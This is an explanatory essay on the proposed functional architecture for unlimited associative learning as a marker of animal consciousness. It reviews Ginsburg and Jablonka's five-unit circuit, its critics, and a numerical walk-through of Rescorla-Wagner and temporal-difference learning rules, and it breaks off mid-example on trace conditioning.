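# The functional architecture proposed for unlimited associative learning

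## What unlimited associative learning is, and why it was given an architecture

Unlimited associative learning (UAL) is an open-ended kind of learning from experience. An animal capable of it can attach good or bad value to new and complicated patterns, or to new combinations of its own movements, and can then use what it has learned to learn more. Simona Ginsburg of the Open University of Israel and Eva Jablonka of Tel Aviv University developed the idea as part of a theory of how consciousness evolved. The theory uses "consciousness" in a minimal sense that includes seeing red or feeling pain and doesn't require language or reflection on one's own thoughts. Ginsburg and Jablonka hold that animals capable of UAL are conscious in this sense. With several colleagues, they have also proposed a functional architecture for UAL, which is a plan of the processing units and connections that would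 make it possible.

### Learning by association

A dog salivates at food without any training, but at first it does not salivate at the whirr of the electric tin opener its owners use to open its food. After some weeks in which food regularly follows the whirr, the dog salivates at the whirr alone. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus, because the response to it needs no learning, and the whirr the conditioned stimulus. The food is also the reinforcement, the event that strengthens the association. Reinforcement can be rewarding, like food, or punishing, like a shock. Learning of this type, in which one event comes to predict another, is called classical or Pavlovian conditioning. If the dog also learns that nudging the cupboard door brings a meal, it has associated its own action with an outcome, which is instrumental or operant conditioning.

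In practice the two usually occur together, since a dog that nudges the cupboard also learns something about the cupboard. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, therefore prefer to distinguish learning about the world from learning about one's own actions. They also stress that repetition alone does not produce learning. If the dog already expects food when a light comes on, it learns little about the whirr when the whirr is added to the light, an effect psychologists call blocking. Learning depends on the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected.

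### The five features of UAL

Conditioning in general is too common to be of much use as a sign of consciousness. Birch (2019), in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, points to experiments in which people learned about images shown too briefly to see, and to others in which rats with severed spinal cords learned about shocks to the legs, though no signal from the legs could reach the brain. Ginsburg and Jablonka needed a narrower category. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, define it by five features:

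1. The conditioned stimulus can be a compound stimulus, that is, several features that the animal learns as one pattern, such as a particular colour, sound and smell together.
2. The stimulus can be novel, in the sense that it triggers no reflex and has no earlier association with reward or punishment.
3. A stimulus that the animal has already learned about can serve as reinforcement for learning about another (second-order conditioning), so that long chains of associations can grow.
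4. The animal can learn across a time gap, when the conditioned stimulus has ended before the unconditioned stimulus begins (trace conditioning).
5. The value of a stimulus or action can change quickly when circumstances change, for instance when a good food turns bad.

To learn about a compound stimulus, an animal has to treat the combination as distinct from its parts. Bronfman and colleagues give the case of an animal that is punished after stimulus A or stimulus B alone, but rewarded when A and B appear together. An animal that only added up what it had learned about A and B would expect the pair to be worse than either alone.

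"Unlimited" is a comparative term. Constraints remain, and a species may find some associations much easier than others, but the possibilities far outnumber what an animal could learn in its lifetime. For example, thirty features that can each be present or absent make about a billion patterns, and an animal that learned one pattern a minute without stopping would need about two thousand years to learn them all.

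Limited associative learning involves only simple stimuli or reflexes that the animal already has. According to Bronfman and colleagues, the sea slug *Aplysia californica* can only change the strength of links between stimuli that already trigger reflexes, so it does not meet the novelty requirement. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can associate each part of a compound stimulus with reinforcement, but in 2016 they knew of no evidence that it could learn the whole as distinct from the parts. In *Evolutionary transitions in learning and cognition* (2021), Ginsburg and Jablonka treat the two kinds of learning as successive evolutionary transitions with different requirements for the nervous system. They link limited associative learning to a centralised nervous system and a brain whose regions have begun to differ, and UAL to a hierarchical brain with dedicated networks for memory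 and value.

Birch and colleagues concede that none of the five features logically implies the others, but argue that they belong together because of how animals live. An animal often meets only part of a familiar pattern and has to complete it. Once the completed pattern has a value, learning to associate something else with the fragment is a form of second-order conditioning. Comparing two patterns means keeping one in mind while inspecting the other, which is close to what trace conditioning requires. And since a predator can move into a feeding place overnight, all this learning would be of little use if the animal could not revise it. The argument is reasonable, but the direct evidence was thin in 2020. Researchers had usually tested the features separately, and Birch and colleagues knew of no test of second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli in any animal. They suggest testing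 the proposed cluster through damage to the hippocampus, which impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats. If the features do form a cluster, the same damage should impair the others to some extent.

The definition of unlimited associative learning has also changed. The 2016 version had three features (compound stimuli, novelty and second-order conditioning), and Bronfman and colleagues said their diagram did not explicitly show trace conditioning. The first published circuit therefore describes a somewhat narrower ability than the term now covers.

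### Gánti's method

The idea of using a single ability as a marker comes from research on the origin of life. Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemical engineer, asked in a 1971 book what the simplest living thing would have to contain. Ginsburg and Jablonka (2015), in *The teleological transitions in evolution*, divide his strategy into three steps: list the basic characteristics of a living system, build a dynamic model that has them, and identify one capacity of the model that can mark the start of life.

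The UAL theorists' list has eight entries, which they treat as jointly enough for life: a boundary, metabolism, stability, information storage, regulation of the internal environment, growth, reproduction and death. According to Deplazes-Zemp (2016), in *Artificial Cell Research as a Field that Connects Chemical, Biological and Philosophical Questions*, Gánti himself set out five criteria that every living organism must meet (unity, metabolism, stability, an information-carrying subsystem and regulation) and three that matter for the survival of the living world (growth and reproduction, hereditary change, and mortality). An individual may lack the latter three and still be alive, as a sterile mule is without being able to reproduce.

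His model, the chemoton, is an imaginary minimal cell with three chemical subsystems. A metabolic cycle takes in a nutrient, gives off waste, and makes more of itself along with raw materials for the other two. An information subsystem copies long molecules from a template. The copying releases by-products that go into the third subsystem, the membrane, which therefore grows in step with the copying. Marshall (2020), in *He may have found the key to the origins of life*, recounts that the first version had no membrane, and that Gánti added one after a journalist pointed out that the chemicals would drift apart in water. This shows how toy models can be useful, because the gap came to light only when someone tried to picture the parts working together.

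Unlimited heredity is the capacity that marks the arrival of life. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, who developed this part of the theory, contrasted replicators that have only a few stable states with those that can encode a practically infinite number of varieties. The term is comparative here too, and *A New Replicator* cites Szathmáry's later remark that heredity is limited when there are fewer possible types than individuals present. DNA is the only known biochemical system with unlimited heredity. Such a system seems to need everything else on the list, since a long molecule copying itself in an unstructured chemical soup would soon fall apart.

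Birch and colleagues call this sort of trait a transition marker, meaning that its presence is evidence that a major evolutionary transition is complete. Viruses look like a counterexample, because they have unlimited heredity and arguably are not alive. The reply is that viruses copy themselves only inside living hosts, so they could not exist in a world without cells. The marker concerns the original way of achieving unlimited heredity, so later systems that depend on the original are not counterexamples.

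### The same steps for consciousness

The list for consciousness comes from a survey of what philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists already emphasise. It had seven entries in 2016 and eight by 2020, because the entry on self and embodiment had become two. The table gives the 2020 list, with Birch and colleagues' reason for thinking that UAL needs each capacity.

| Capacity | Meaning | Why UAL would need it |
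|---|---|---|
| Global accessibility and broadcast | Information from perception, memory and evaluation comes together and goes back out to many systems | To combine information from several senses |
| Binding and differentiation | The animal perceives whole objects, with parts it can still tell apart | To form compound stimuli |
| Selective attention and exclusion | Some stimuli stand out and others recede | To pick a compound stimulus out of its background |
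| Intentionality | The animal represents the world and its own body | To store associations about particular stimuli |
| Integration over time | Information persists and accumulates from one moment to the next | To learn chains of associations |
| An evaluative system | Stimuli and actions have positive or negative value | To make reinforcement possible |
| Agency and embodiment | The animal selects actions and carries them out with a body | To learn associations between actions |
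| Self/other registration | The animal distinguishes the effects of its own movements from outside events | To avoid confusing the two while learning |

The claim made about the list changed along with its length. Bronfman and colleagues called the entries individually necessary and jointly sufficient for minimal consciousness. The 2020 paper drops the claim that each is necessary, which does not weaken the argument. Someone who believes that all matter is conscious, and so thinks none of the eight capacities is necessary, can still agree that a creature with all of them is conscious.

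The parallel with Gánti is looser at the second step. He had a model of the minimal system and could pick a marker from among its capacities. Bronfman and colleagues thought a model that generates everything on the consciousness list was still far off, so they took what they called a more roundabout way. They chose the marker first, then worked back from UAL to the system that enables it. They call this reverse engineering, and it is why UAL has an architecture. The architecture plays the role of Gánti's chemoton, but it is derived from what UAL requires. It is also much less specific than Gánti's model, which came with chemical equations.

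### Three claims

The theory runs from learning to consciousness by way of the architecture, and three claims along this route are easy to confuse.

- The architecture claim: UAL needs a certain functional architecture.
- The sufficiency claim: in a living organism, that architecture is enough for consciousness.
- The marker claim: UAL is therefore evidence that an animal is conscious.

The marker claim follows from the other two. It treats UAL as evidence of consciousness, but an animal that fails every test of UAL may still be conscious. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, apply this to newborn babies, who cannot yet show UAL because it requires stored memories, but are born with the architecture already active.

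Some philosophers reject the sufficiency claim because they hold that a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents that state to itself, and none of the eight capacities amounts to this. Experiments on stimuli that people do not consciously notice bear on the marker claim. In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues predicted that even first-order learning about novel compound stimuli requires consciousness. But Birch describes a study by Lipp and colleagues in which people came to show a fear response to pictures, some of them of wallabies, that appeared too briefly to see and ended with a shock. This seems to count against the 2016 prediction, but not against UAL as a whole, because nobody had shown second-order conditioning with such pictures. Birch also knew of no experiment that had looked for it and failed to find it.

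Birch and colleagues predict that a person can perform UAL on a stimulus when, and only when, they consciously experience it. A case of unconscious UAL would falsify that prediction. But Browning and Veit (2021), in *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness*, point out that the marker claim could still hold, because it might be that only creatures with the architecture for consciousness can perform UAL, even if they sometimes do so unconsciously.

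The architecture claim is also in tension with the sufficiency claim. Birch and colleagues observe that a longer and more demanding list is more plausibly sufficient for consciousness, but when they argue that UAL needs the items on it, they ask only for "some basic form" of most of them. A richer reading of a word like "broadcast" or "agency" makes it more plausible that the architecture is sufficient for consciousness, but less plausible that UAL requires it.

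Much of the architecture claim can be examined without first deciding what consciousness is. Bronfman and colleagues derive the architecture from the definition of UAL. Learning compound stimuli requires a mechanism that combines features into wholes, and they argue that this mechanism must have several levels, with predictions passing down and errors passing up. Evolution cannot have assigned a value to a pattern that no ancestor ever met, so the value of a novel stimulus has to come from experience and from the animal's present state. Water, for example, is a much stronger reward for a thirsty animal than for one that has just drunk. Recognising a compound stimulus later requires a memory that stores whole patterns. The proposed architecture therefore has sensory, motor, value and memory units joined to an association unit by two-way connections.

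Some steps of this derivation are less secure than others. Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, describe nervous systems in simple worms where information flows mostly one way, from sensation to movement. They cite evidence that worms can nevertheless learn across several senses and show patterning, in which an animal responds to a combination differently from its parts. If that is right, compound learning alone does not require an architecture dominated by two-way connections. Barron and colleagues see a clearer role for such connections in the insect brain, where circulating signals can stay active after a stimulus has gone and so support learning across a time gap, as in trace conditioning. On that evidence, trace conditioning, which the 2016 diagram left out, is a stronger reason to propose two-way connections than the compound stimuli the diagram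 was drawn to explain.

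## The 2016 circuit, unit by unit

Bronfman and colleagues drew the circuit as one figure with three panels. One shows an animal learning about the world, another shows it learning about its own actions, and the last shows the usual mixture of the two. All three contain the same units but differ in which event starts the learning. They based the design on the argument that UAL requires three mechanisms, one to bind features together, one to assign value, and one to store compound patterns.

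### Binding, value and memory

Bronfman and colleagues argue that combining a ball's blackness, roundness and rigidity into one compound stimulus requires several levels of processing, each responding to something more specific than the level below. They also say the hierarchy must be predictive, which requires connections in both directions between levels. In hierarchical predictive coding, the theory they rely on, a higher level sends down a prediction of the signal from the level below. Any difference between the predicted and actual signals travels back up as a sensory prediction error, and the higher level adjusts its prediction.

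The case for prediction is weaker than the case for hierarchy. It is based on the role of reward prediction error in learning, which is evidence that an animal compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected. But this doesn't show that the animal must also predict colours and shapes to perceive them, since a one-way hierarchy could combine the features and a later stage could compare the rewards. Bronfman and colleagues themselves remark that peripheral circuits can produce blocking, so the comparison doesn't seem to need a hierarchy.

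Ginsburg and Jablonka, who wrote the 2016 paper with Bronfman, were later more cautious. In *The learning-consciousness connection*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2021) call a simplified version of the architecture "compatible with, but not committed to" predictive processing. They also accept that a network with only one-way connections could in theory achieve UAL, though they see no reason to think one could realistically have evolved. The downward predictions in the 2016 figure are therefore best read as a hypothesis about how animals achieve UAL.

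The second mechanism is a value system that draws on the body's current state and on earlier learning. Bronfman and colleagues use "value" in a third-person sense, to mean whatever in the nervous system lets an animal change its behaviour according to what matters in its surroundings. The word does not imply feeling, which is important for the wider theory because an argument from value to consciousness would be circular if value already meant felt pleasure or pain.

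The 2016 example of a value system is the dopamine neurons of mammals. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a part of the midbrain, signal reward prediction error: they fire more when an unexpected reward arrives, at their usual rate when an expected one arrives, and less when an expected one fails to come. In slides from a later talk, *Consciousness as we know it* (2018), Jablonka, Ginsburg and Bronfman state more broadly that the value system must be able to assign value to any compound input.

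The third mechanism is a distinct memory for compound patterns. Bronfman and colleagues propose that it is used for prediction as well as recognition. They cite evidence that the human hippocampus can complete a stored pattern from partial input and send the result to the cortex, which uses it to predict what the senses will detect. They call a stored pattern an engram, the usual term for a physical memory trace.

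### The five units and their levels

Circles in the figure represent functional units, and squares represent receptors and effectors such as muscles. Solid arrows show signals travelling upwards or sideways, and dashed arrows show signals travelling down. Small ellipses mark local points where an association forms.

The figure has three levels. At the lowest, primary sensory units handle single features such as blackness or roundness. Their counterparts for action are central pattern generators, circuits that produce a ready-made movement such as a bite or a step. The two higher levels contain the integrating units.

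| Unit | What it receives | What it does | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory integrating unit (SIU) | Features of the outside world and signals from inside the body, plus context from memory | Builds compound stimuli and so models the world and the body | Predictions to the primary sensory units, and a "discrepancy signal" towards the association unit |
| Motor integrating unit (MIU) | Signals about the body's position, movement and internal state, plus traces of past actions | Combines movements into compound actions and so models what the animal might do next | Commands to the pattern generators, and an efference copy |
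| Value unit (REIU) | Rewards and punishments through receptors of their own, and the current state of the body | Assigns value to stimuli and actions | Activation to the association and motor units |
| Association unit (AU) | Signals from the sensory, motor and value units | Relates stimulus, action and reinforcement, and updates the model of the world | An error signal to the local association points, and changes to the memory unit |
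| Memory unit (MEMU) | Compound patterns, and the relations between them | Stores them as engrams | Context and expectations to the sensory and motor units |

The name "association unit" is a little misleading, because the association forms at a local point between the sensory and motor units. The association unit sends the error signal that changes the association, and also revises the corresponding engram in the memory unit. The result of learning is therefore stored in two places, and the figure doesn't show whether either could work without the other.

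The division of labour between the value and association units is also unclear. Bronfman and colleagues say that the value unit monitors the body's state and assigns value based on how far that state is from balance, but that the association unit computes this distance. In a thirsty animal, the value unit would then need a result from the association unit before it could treat water as a strong reward, while the association unit itself needs signals from the value unit. Two-way connections make such a loop possible, but the model doesn't specify how the loop settles.

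### A ball at T1, food at T2

The paper's example of world learning begins at time T1, when the animal explores a ball by moving its eyes over it and touching it. Three receptors respond, one to the ball's blackness, one to its roundness and one to its rigidity, and each sends its signal to a primary sensory unit. The sensory integrating unit combines the signals into one compound stimulus, using predictions based on the information it already has about the scene and on input from the memory unit. The ball is new to the animal, so it triggers no response yet.

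When food arrives at T2, a fourth receptor and a fourth sensory unit carry the signal to the value unit. The sensory, motor and value units then activate the association unit, which updates the animal's model of the world to include the relation between ball and food. The association unit also sends out a prediction error, which Bronfman and colleagues write as λ(t) − V(t), where λ is the reward received and V is the reward predicted at T1. The first time this happens, the animal has no reason to expect food from a ball, so V should be close to zero and the error should be large.

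The error signal goes to the local point between the sensory and motor units and strengthens the connection there in proportion to the signal's size. At the same time, the association unit revises the engram in the memory unit. The food also produces its own response. The value unit activates the motor unit, which activates a pattern generator that drives a muscle. If the response to this food is a bite, the motor unit is driving a bite just as the error signal arrives. When the animal meets the ball again, the engram primes the connection between the sensory and motor units, and the ball alone sets off the bite.

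Bronfman and colleagues write that the association grows stronger whenever the error differs from zero, but this wording can't be quite right. If the ball appears without the expected food, λ is smaller than V and the error is negative, which should weaken the association. Their formula gives the correct result in this case, and the dopamine neurons they describe respond accordingly.

Read literally, the worked example gives the animal only a link from a stimulus to a movement. If the food later turned bad, an animal with only that link would still bite when it saw the ball, because the link contains no information about the reward. Rapid change of value had become a defining feature of UAL by 2020, though it was not one in 2016. The circuit could allow for it if the engram also recorded which reward the ball predicts, or if the value unit could hold back the motor unit when the reward was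 no longer worth having. The figure contains connections that might do either job, since the body's state influences both the sensory and the motor unit, but the worked example doesn't use them this way.

The memory unit provides one of the model's few direct links to experiments on people. Bronfman and colleagues cite evidence that people can learn a conditioned response to angry faces shown too briefly to notice, but not to flowers or mushrooms shown the same way. They suggest that a novel compound seen briefly is too poorly integrated to form an engram, whereas an angry face already has one, which even a degraded signal can prime. If so, a picture that someone has learned about consciously should later produce the response when shown too briefly to notice, which Jablonka and colleagues list among the theory's predictions. The wallaby pictures that Birch describes are hard to reconcile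 with the claim about novel compounds, because people did learn about those pictures, and at least some were novel. The prediction about pictures already learned could still be correct.

### Learning from one's own actions

Self-learning starts in the motor integrating unit. At T1 the unit uses several pattern generators to put together a compound action, such as pressing a button, turning a dial and jumping. Past behaviour stored in the memory unit influences the choice of action, and whether the action is rewarded depends on the circumstances. The association unit relates the action to the reward and sends an error signal to the local association point. The animal then stores the action as a whole, both at that point and in the memory unit. It also learns the order of the movements, so the same three movements in a different order count as a different action.

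Both of these panels are idealisations. The animal in the ball example also has to move its eyes and touch the ball, but the food doesn't depend on those movements. In most real conditioning the two kinds of learning are mixed, as the third panel shows. At T1 the animal's action changes its surroundings, at T2 it perceives the result as a compound stimulus, and at T3 the reward arrives. A dog that nudges a cupboard door might see the door swing open, hear it creak, and then get its meal. It learns about both the nudge and the open, creaking door, because the error signal affects the connections between the motor and sensory units.

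The panel doesn't show how the circuit assigns credit between the creak and the nudge when only one of them mattered. If the door opens by itself every evening at feeding time, the nudge is useless, but it comes before the meal as reliably as the creak does. An animal could discover this by not nudging, but the circuit would then have to compare evenings with and without the nudge.

### Three kinds of prediction

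Bronfman and colleagues use the language of prediction and error for three different things. Suppose an animal has learned that food follows the ball. When it moves its eyes, the image of the ball slides across its retina, but if the animal has predicted this effect of its own movement, it won't react as though the ball had moved. If it then touches the ball and finds it unexpectedly soft, that is a sensory prediction error, which can happen even if the food arrives as usual. If on another day the ball looks and feels as expected but no food comes, that is a reward prediction error.

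Den Ouden, Kok and de Lange (2012), in *How Prediction Errors Shape Perception, Attention, and Motivation*, reviewed reports of error signals across the brain and concluded that many regions compute such errors. But the content and function of the signals can differ greatly, depending on the connections into and out of the circuit where they arise. If a diagram like this one includes a unit that handles prediction errors, it therefore also has to show what the unit compares and where the result goes.

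**Predicting reward.** The review *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* explains that a reward prediction error, unlike sensory and motor errors, has a sign that shows whether an outcome was better or worse than expected. In the worked example, the association unit sends this error. In the discussion of mammals, though, Bronfman and colleagues assign the value system to circuits based on dopamine neurons, which signal the reward prediction error themselves. So the comparison could take place in the value unit or the association unit. The location of the prediction V is also uncertain. It might be part of the engram or simply the strength of the connection between the sensory and motor units.

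**Predicting sensory signals.** This is the clearest of the three. The sensory integrating unit sends predictions to the primary sensory units, which send back the differences between the predicted and actual signals. Bronfman and colleagues add that each level weights an error by its reliability, which predictive coding theorists call precision, and they treat attention as a product of this weighting. Their proposed mechanism is inhibition between competing signals at the same level, but the figure omits it. The figure does show a discrepancy signal from the sensory integrating unit towards the association unit. Bronfman and colleagues don't define this signal, but it may be the sensory error that the lower levels haven't resolved.

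**Predicting the effects of one's own movement.** The prediction starts from an efference copy, which is a copy of a motor command, sent to sensory parts of the nervous system. Many biologists call it a corollary discharge, a term with a slightly different meaning. Bronfman and colleagues say that in nematodes and sea slugs, the copy inhibits the reflex that the animal's own movement would otherwise trigger. *A primer on corollary discharges* describes a similar role in crickets and a wider range of uses in vertebrates such as bats and songbirds, including learning to coordinate movement with sensation.

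Simple inhibition works badly for long and complicated movements, because the animal would be insensitive to outside events while it moved. As *A History of Corollary Discharge* recounts, von Holst and Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system instead forms a "negative image" of the sensations it expects from a movement. The image cancels those sensations and leaves others intact. It also has to be adjustable, since the same movement can produce different sensations when the surroundings change. Biologists first found an adjustable version in mormyrids, a family of fish that sense weak electric fields.

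Bronfman and colleagues similarly distinguish animals with a small set of fixed movements, which can manage with inhibition, from animals that perform varied sequences, which need a model of their own body that they can keep updating. The efference copy by itself is therefore not a sign of UAL, and only the updatable body model could be specific to animals with UAL. In *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg go further and say that all organisms distinguish in some way between stimuli they cause and identical stimuli from outside. They regard this as a precursor of the self that involves no mental states.

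The figure is least clear about where the efference copy goes. An efference copy usually goes to a sensory region, where it can cancel the effects of movement. In the ball example, however, Bronfman and colleagues say that the association unit bases its error signal on the sensory unit's discrepancy signal and the motor unit's efference copy. In the same sentence, they define the error as reward received minus reward predicted. These can't be the same quantity, because an efference copy carries information about a commanded movement, not about the reward received or predicted.

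On a more charitable reading, the association unit has two tasks. It could first use the discrepancy signal and the efference copy to identify which events were unexpected and which of those the animal caused. It could then use the difference in reward to set how much the association changes. This would explain the connections, but it is a reconstruction, and anyone building the circuit would have to add the missing steps.

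Distinguishing the three kinds also resolves an apparent conflict with the 2021 account. In the 2016 circuit, the association unit sends out errors, whereas Birch and colleagues suggest that it sends out predictions and receives errors. A single unit could do both, because the errors sent out in the 2016 circuit concern reward, while the predictions in the 2021 account concern sensory and motor signals.

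### What the figure leaves out

The first of several omissions that Bronfman and colleagues list is second-order conditioning, which is part of their definition of UAL. They say the model can easily accommodate it, because many stimuli can excite the sensory integrating unit. A second compound could become linked to the ball if the two occurred close together and the error was not zero. But the formula includes only reward received, and a ball without food brings none. A light that came on before the ball would gain no positive value unless the circuit also treated the ball's learned value as a kind of reward.

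The figure also leaves out trace conditioning, in which the gap between the stimulus and the reward may last a minute or more. Bronfman and colleagues believe that back-and-forth signalling keeps a compound percept active for longer than a one-way process would, and that this persistence is the basis of trace conditioning. The figure includes the necessary loops but doesn't show how long activity in them lasts. Even in the ball example, some activity must persist if the ball is gone by the time the food appears.

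Real brains also have more levels than the figure does. A compound at one level is a component at the next, so a black, round, rigid ball might be one part of a familiar place. Finally, the figure leaves out background factors: the shape of the body, chemical changes inside neurons that may store memories, and the effects of hormones and the immune system on reinforcement and integration. Bronfman and colleagues say that any minimally conscious system reconstructed from UAL must include hormonal and immune factors, along with the electric fields of living tissue. So when they claim that the architecture is enough for consciousness in a living organism, they mean more than the five units and their connections.

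Ginsburg and Jablonka returned to the model in chapter 8 of their book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019). According to Birch and colleagues, they try there to do for consciousness what the chemoton did for life, by showing how the listed capacities interact to make UAL possible. The chapter's diagram, like the one from 2016, specifies the order in which inputs and outputs occur. *Unlimited associative learning*, a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, describes the same scheme of predictions and errors passing between layers. Its author notes in a comment that the book builds up its models gradually, while the paper presents everything at once. According to Birch, the definition in the book still has the same three features as in the 2016 paper.

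### Functions and anatomical parts

The five units are functions, and Bronfman and colleagues warn that they need not correspond to five separate parts of a brain. Two functions may share some or all of their neural tissue. Their example is the mushroom bodies of insects, paired brain structures where dopamine signals about value meet signals about smell. They help the insect both recognise a compound smell and remember it.

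Allowing the units to overlap is sensible, because evolution need not keep different functions in separate structures, but it is in tension with the demand for a "dedicated" or "distinct" memory. If the memory unit can overlap completely with the sensory unit, the two would have to be distinguished by function rather than location. For instance, an injury or a drug might stop an animal from recognising familiar compounds while leaving it able to perceive new ones. If no such separation is possible, "memory unit" may mean only that the sensory unit changes with experience, and a great many learning systems would then have one.

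## What the circuit has to compute: an example in numbers

A numerical example gives a rough idea of how much of this circuit UAL needs. An imaginary animal faces five tasks in turn: simple conditioning, compound stimuli, second-order conditioning, a time gap, and food that loses its value. It gets new machinery only when it can't do the next task without it. The numbers are made up, but the learning rules are standard in psychology and in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward.

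### Simple learning and blocking

The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known rule for simple conditioning in 1972. It gives each stimulus one number, V, for how strongly the stimulus predicts reward. After each trial, V changes for every stimulus that was present:

change in V = α × (λ − total V of all stimuli present)

λ is the reward received, as in Bronfman and colleagues' formula. Here it is 1 when food comes and 0 when it doesn't. The learning rate α is 0.5, which is high but keeps the example short.

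The animal hears a whirr and then gets food. V starts at 0, so the error is 1 and V rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5, and V rises to 0.75. On the third V reaches 0.875, and it keeps rising towards 1 on later trials.

Blocking needs no extra mechanism. If a light already has a V of 1 when the whirr joins it, the total prediction is 1 and the reward is 1, so the error is 0 and the whirr's V stays at 0. *An exploration of error-driven learning in simple two-layer networks* notes that coding the two stimuli as separate cues is enough to simulate the effect.

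Under this rule, learned values can also fall after a reward. Suppose the animal learns about the light and the whirr separately until each has a V of 1, and then gets a single portion of food after both. It expected 2 and received 1, so the error is −1 and both values drop to 0.5. Rescorla found this effect, called overexpectation, in an experiment. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* uses it to show that unexpected reward, rather than reward itself, drives learning.

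This computation requires one stored number per stimulus, a way to add the numbers, and a way to compare the total with the reward. It does not require a hierarchy, a store of patterns or predictions of sensory signals.

### Two kinds of compound

In Bronfman and colleagues' example, an animal is punished after stimulus A or B alone but rewarded after both together. Adding learned values fails if the animal learns about A and B separately before it encounters them together, but is enough if the three kinds of trial alternate from the start.

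Suppose the animal only has to decide whether to approach, with "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Given equal numbers of each trial and a small learning rate, the Rescorla-Wagner rule settles near a weight of 1/3 for each stimulus, where the pair's error of +1/3 balances the error of −1/3 from each stimulus alone. If the animal approaches whenever the total exceeds 0.5, it gets every case right. If punishment counts as −1, the rule needs one more cue that is always present, such as the cage. Weights of 2 for A, 2 for B and −3 for the cage then predict exactly −1 for A alone, −1 for B alone and 1 for the pair.

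In the reverse problem, negative patterning, A alone and B alone bring food, but the pair does not. No sum with a threshold can solve this. The animal shouldn't respond when neither stimulus is present, so the threshold can't be below zero. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because the animal should respond to A alone and to B alone. The two weights then add up to more than the threshold, so the animal would also respond to the pair.

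Adding a unit that is active only when A and B occur together solves the problem. This unit has a weight of −2, while A and B each have a weight of 1.

| What appears | Approach in the first problem? | Total with weights of 1/3 | Approach in negative patterning? | Total with weights of 1, 1 and −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| A alone | No | 0.33 | Yes | 1 |
| B alone | No | 0.33 | Yes | 1 |
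| A and B | Yes | 0.67 | No | 0 |

The circuit can learn these weights. With a learning rate of 0.5, one round of A, B and AB leaves the weights at 0, 0 and −0.5. After three rounds they are 0.375, 0.375 and −1, and further rounds bring them towards 1, 1 and −2. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* compares such a unit to an interaction term in a regression, which captures the joint effect of two variables beyond their separate effects.

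The paper's own example is therefore weak evidence for a unit that binds features together. Negative patterning is much better evidence, and according to *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning*, both humans and other animals can solve it. Bronfman and colleagues' definition also includes a stricter condition, that the animal should not respond to the same features in a different spatial or temporal arrangement. A plain sum can't meet that condition because it contains no information about arrangement.

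A single conjunction unit takes little computation, but the number of possible units grows quickly with the number of features. The model in *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* adds a unit for every pair of cues, so two stimuli in a familiar setting need six cues, three for the stimuli and the setting and three for the pairs. Thirty features would need 435 pair units, which is still manageable, but patterns can involve more than two features. If a unit can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent or ignore it, thirty features allow about 200 trillion different units. *Learning Agent State Online with Recurrent Generate-and-Test* (2021) gives the general formula, 3 to the power of the number of inputs, and notes that picking candidates at random from so many can slow learning significantly. An animal can't be born with all these units, so it needs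 some way to create the right ones when it meets a new pattern.

### Second-order conditioning

The animal now knows that a ball means food, so V is 1 for the ball. A light comes on, the ball appears while the light is still on, and no food follows. In second-order conditioning, the light should become attractive because it leads to the ball.

The printed formula counts only the reward received, so the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The Rescorla-Wagner rule would then lower V to 0.5 for the ball and to −0.5 for the light. The light would become a signal that food isn't coming, as happens in experiments where a second stimulus reliably cancels an expected reward.

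The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a rule that fixes this. Their temporal-difference error counts the value of whatever comes next as well as any reward:

error = reward + value of the next stimulus − value of the present stimulus

Many versions multiply the next stimulus's value by a number slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less, but this example doesn't need that step. When the ball follows the light, the error for the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. When the food does not come, the error for the ball is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the ball's value falls to 0.5.

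| Trial without food | Error when the ball appears | Light afterwards | Ball afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 |

The light gains value at once, then loses it as the ball stops predicting food. If food still followed the ball on some separate trials, the ball would keep much of its value, and so would the light.

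The Princeton course slides *5 TD learning online* (2022) compare the two rules and trace the error through a trial. In a trained animal, the error is positive when the first signal appears, because nothing predicted that signal, and zero when the expected reward arrives. The dopamine neurons in the 2016 account match this error when the reward arrives, and the temporal-difference rule also explains why they respond to a signal that predicts the reward.

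So second-order conditioning needs one more term in an equation, and it can run on very simple hardware. *High-Order Associative Learning Based on Memristive Circuits for Efficient Learning* (2024) describes a circuit built with memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. One module links food to a ring tone. The state of its memristor sets the voltage for a second module, which links that tone to another, and further modules can extend the chain. But the engineers fix the number of modules in advance, whereas an animal with UAL is supposed to build chains from whatever it encounters.

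### Five steps of silence

In the fourth task, the whirr stops five time steps before the food arrives. The Rescorla-Wagner rule changes V only for stimuli that are present, so the whirr gains no value. The temporal-difference rule doesn't solve this by itself, because there is no stimulus during the silence to acquire value and pass it back to the whirr.

A decaying trace fills the gap. If each step keeps 0.8 of the previous value, the trace of the whirr falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41 and 0.33. Multiplying the change in V by the trace gives 0.5 × 1 × 0.33, so the whirr gains about 0.16 on the first trial instead of 0.5. After twenty steps the trace would be down to 0.01 and the animal would learn almost nothing. Keeping 0.95 per step would leave 0.36 after twenty steps, but traces of irrelevant stimuli would last just as long.

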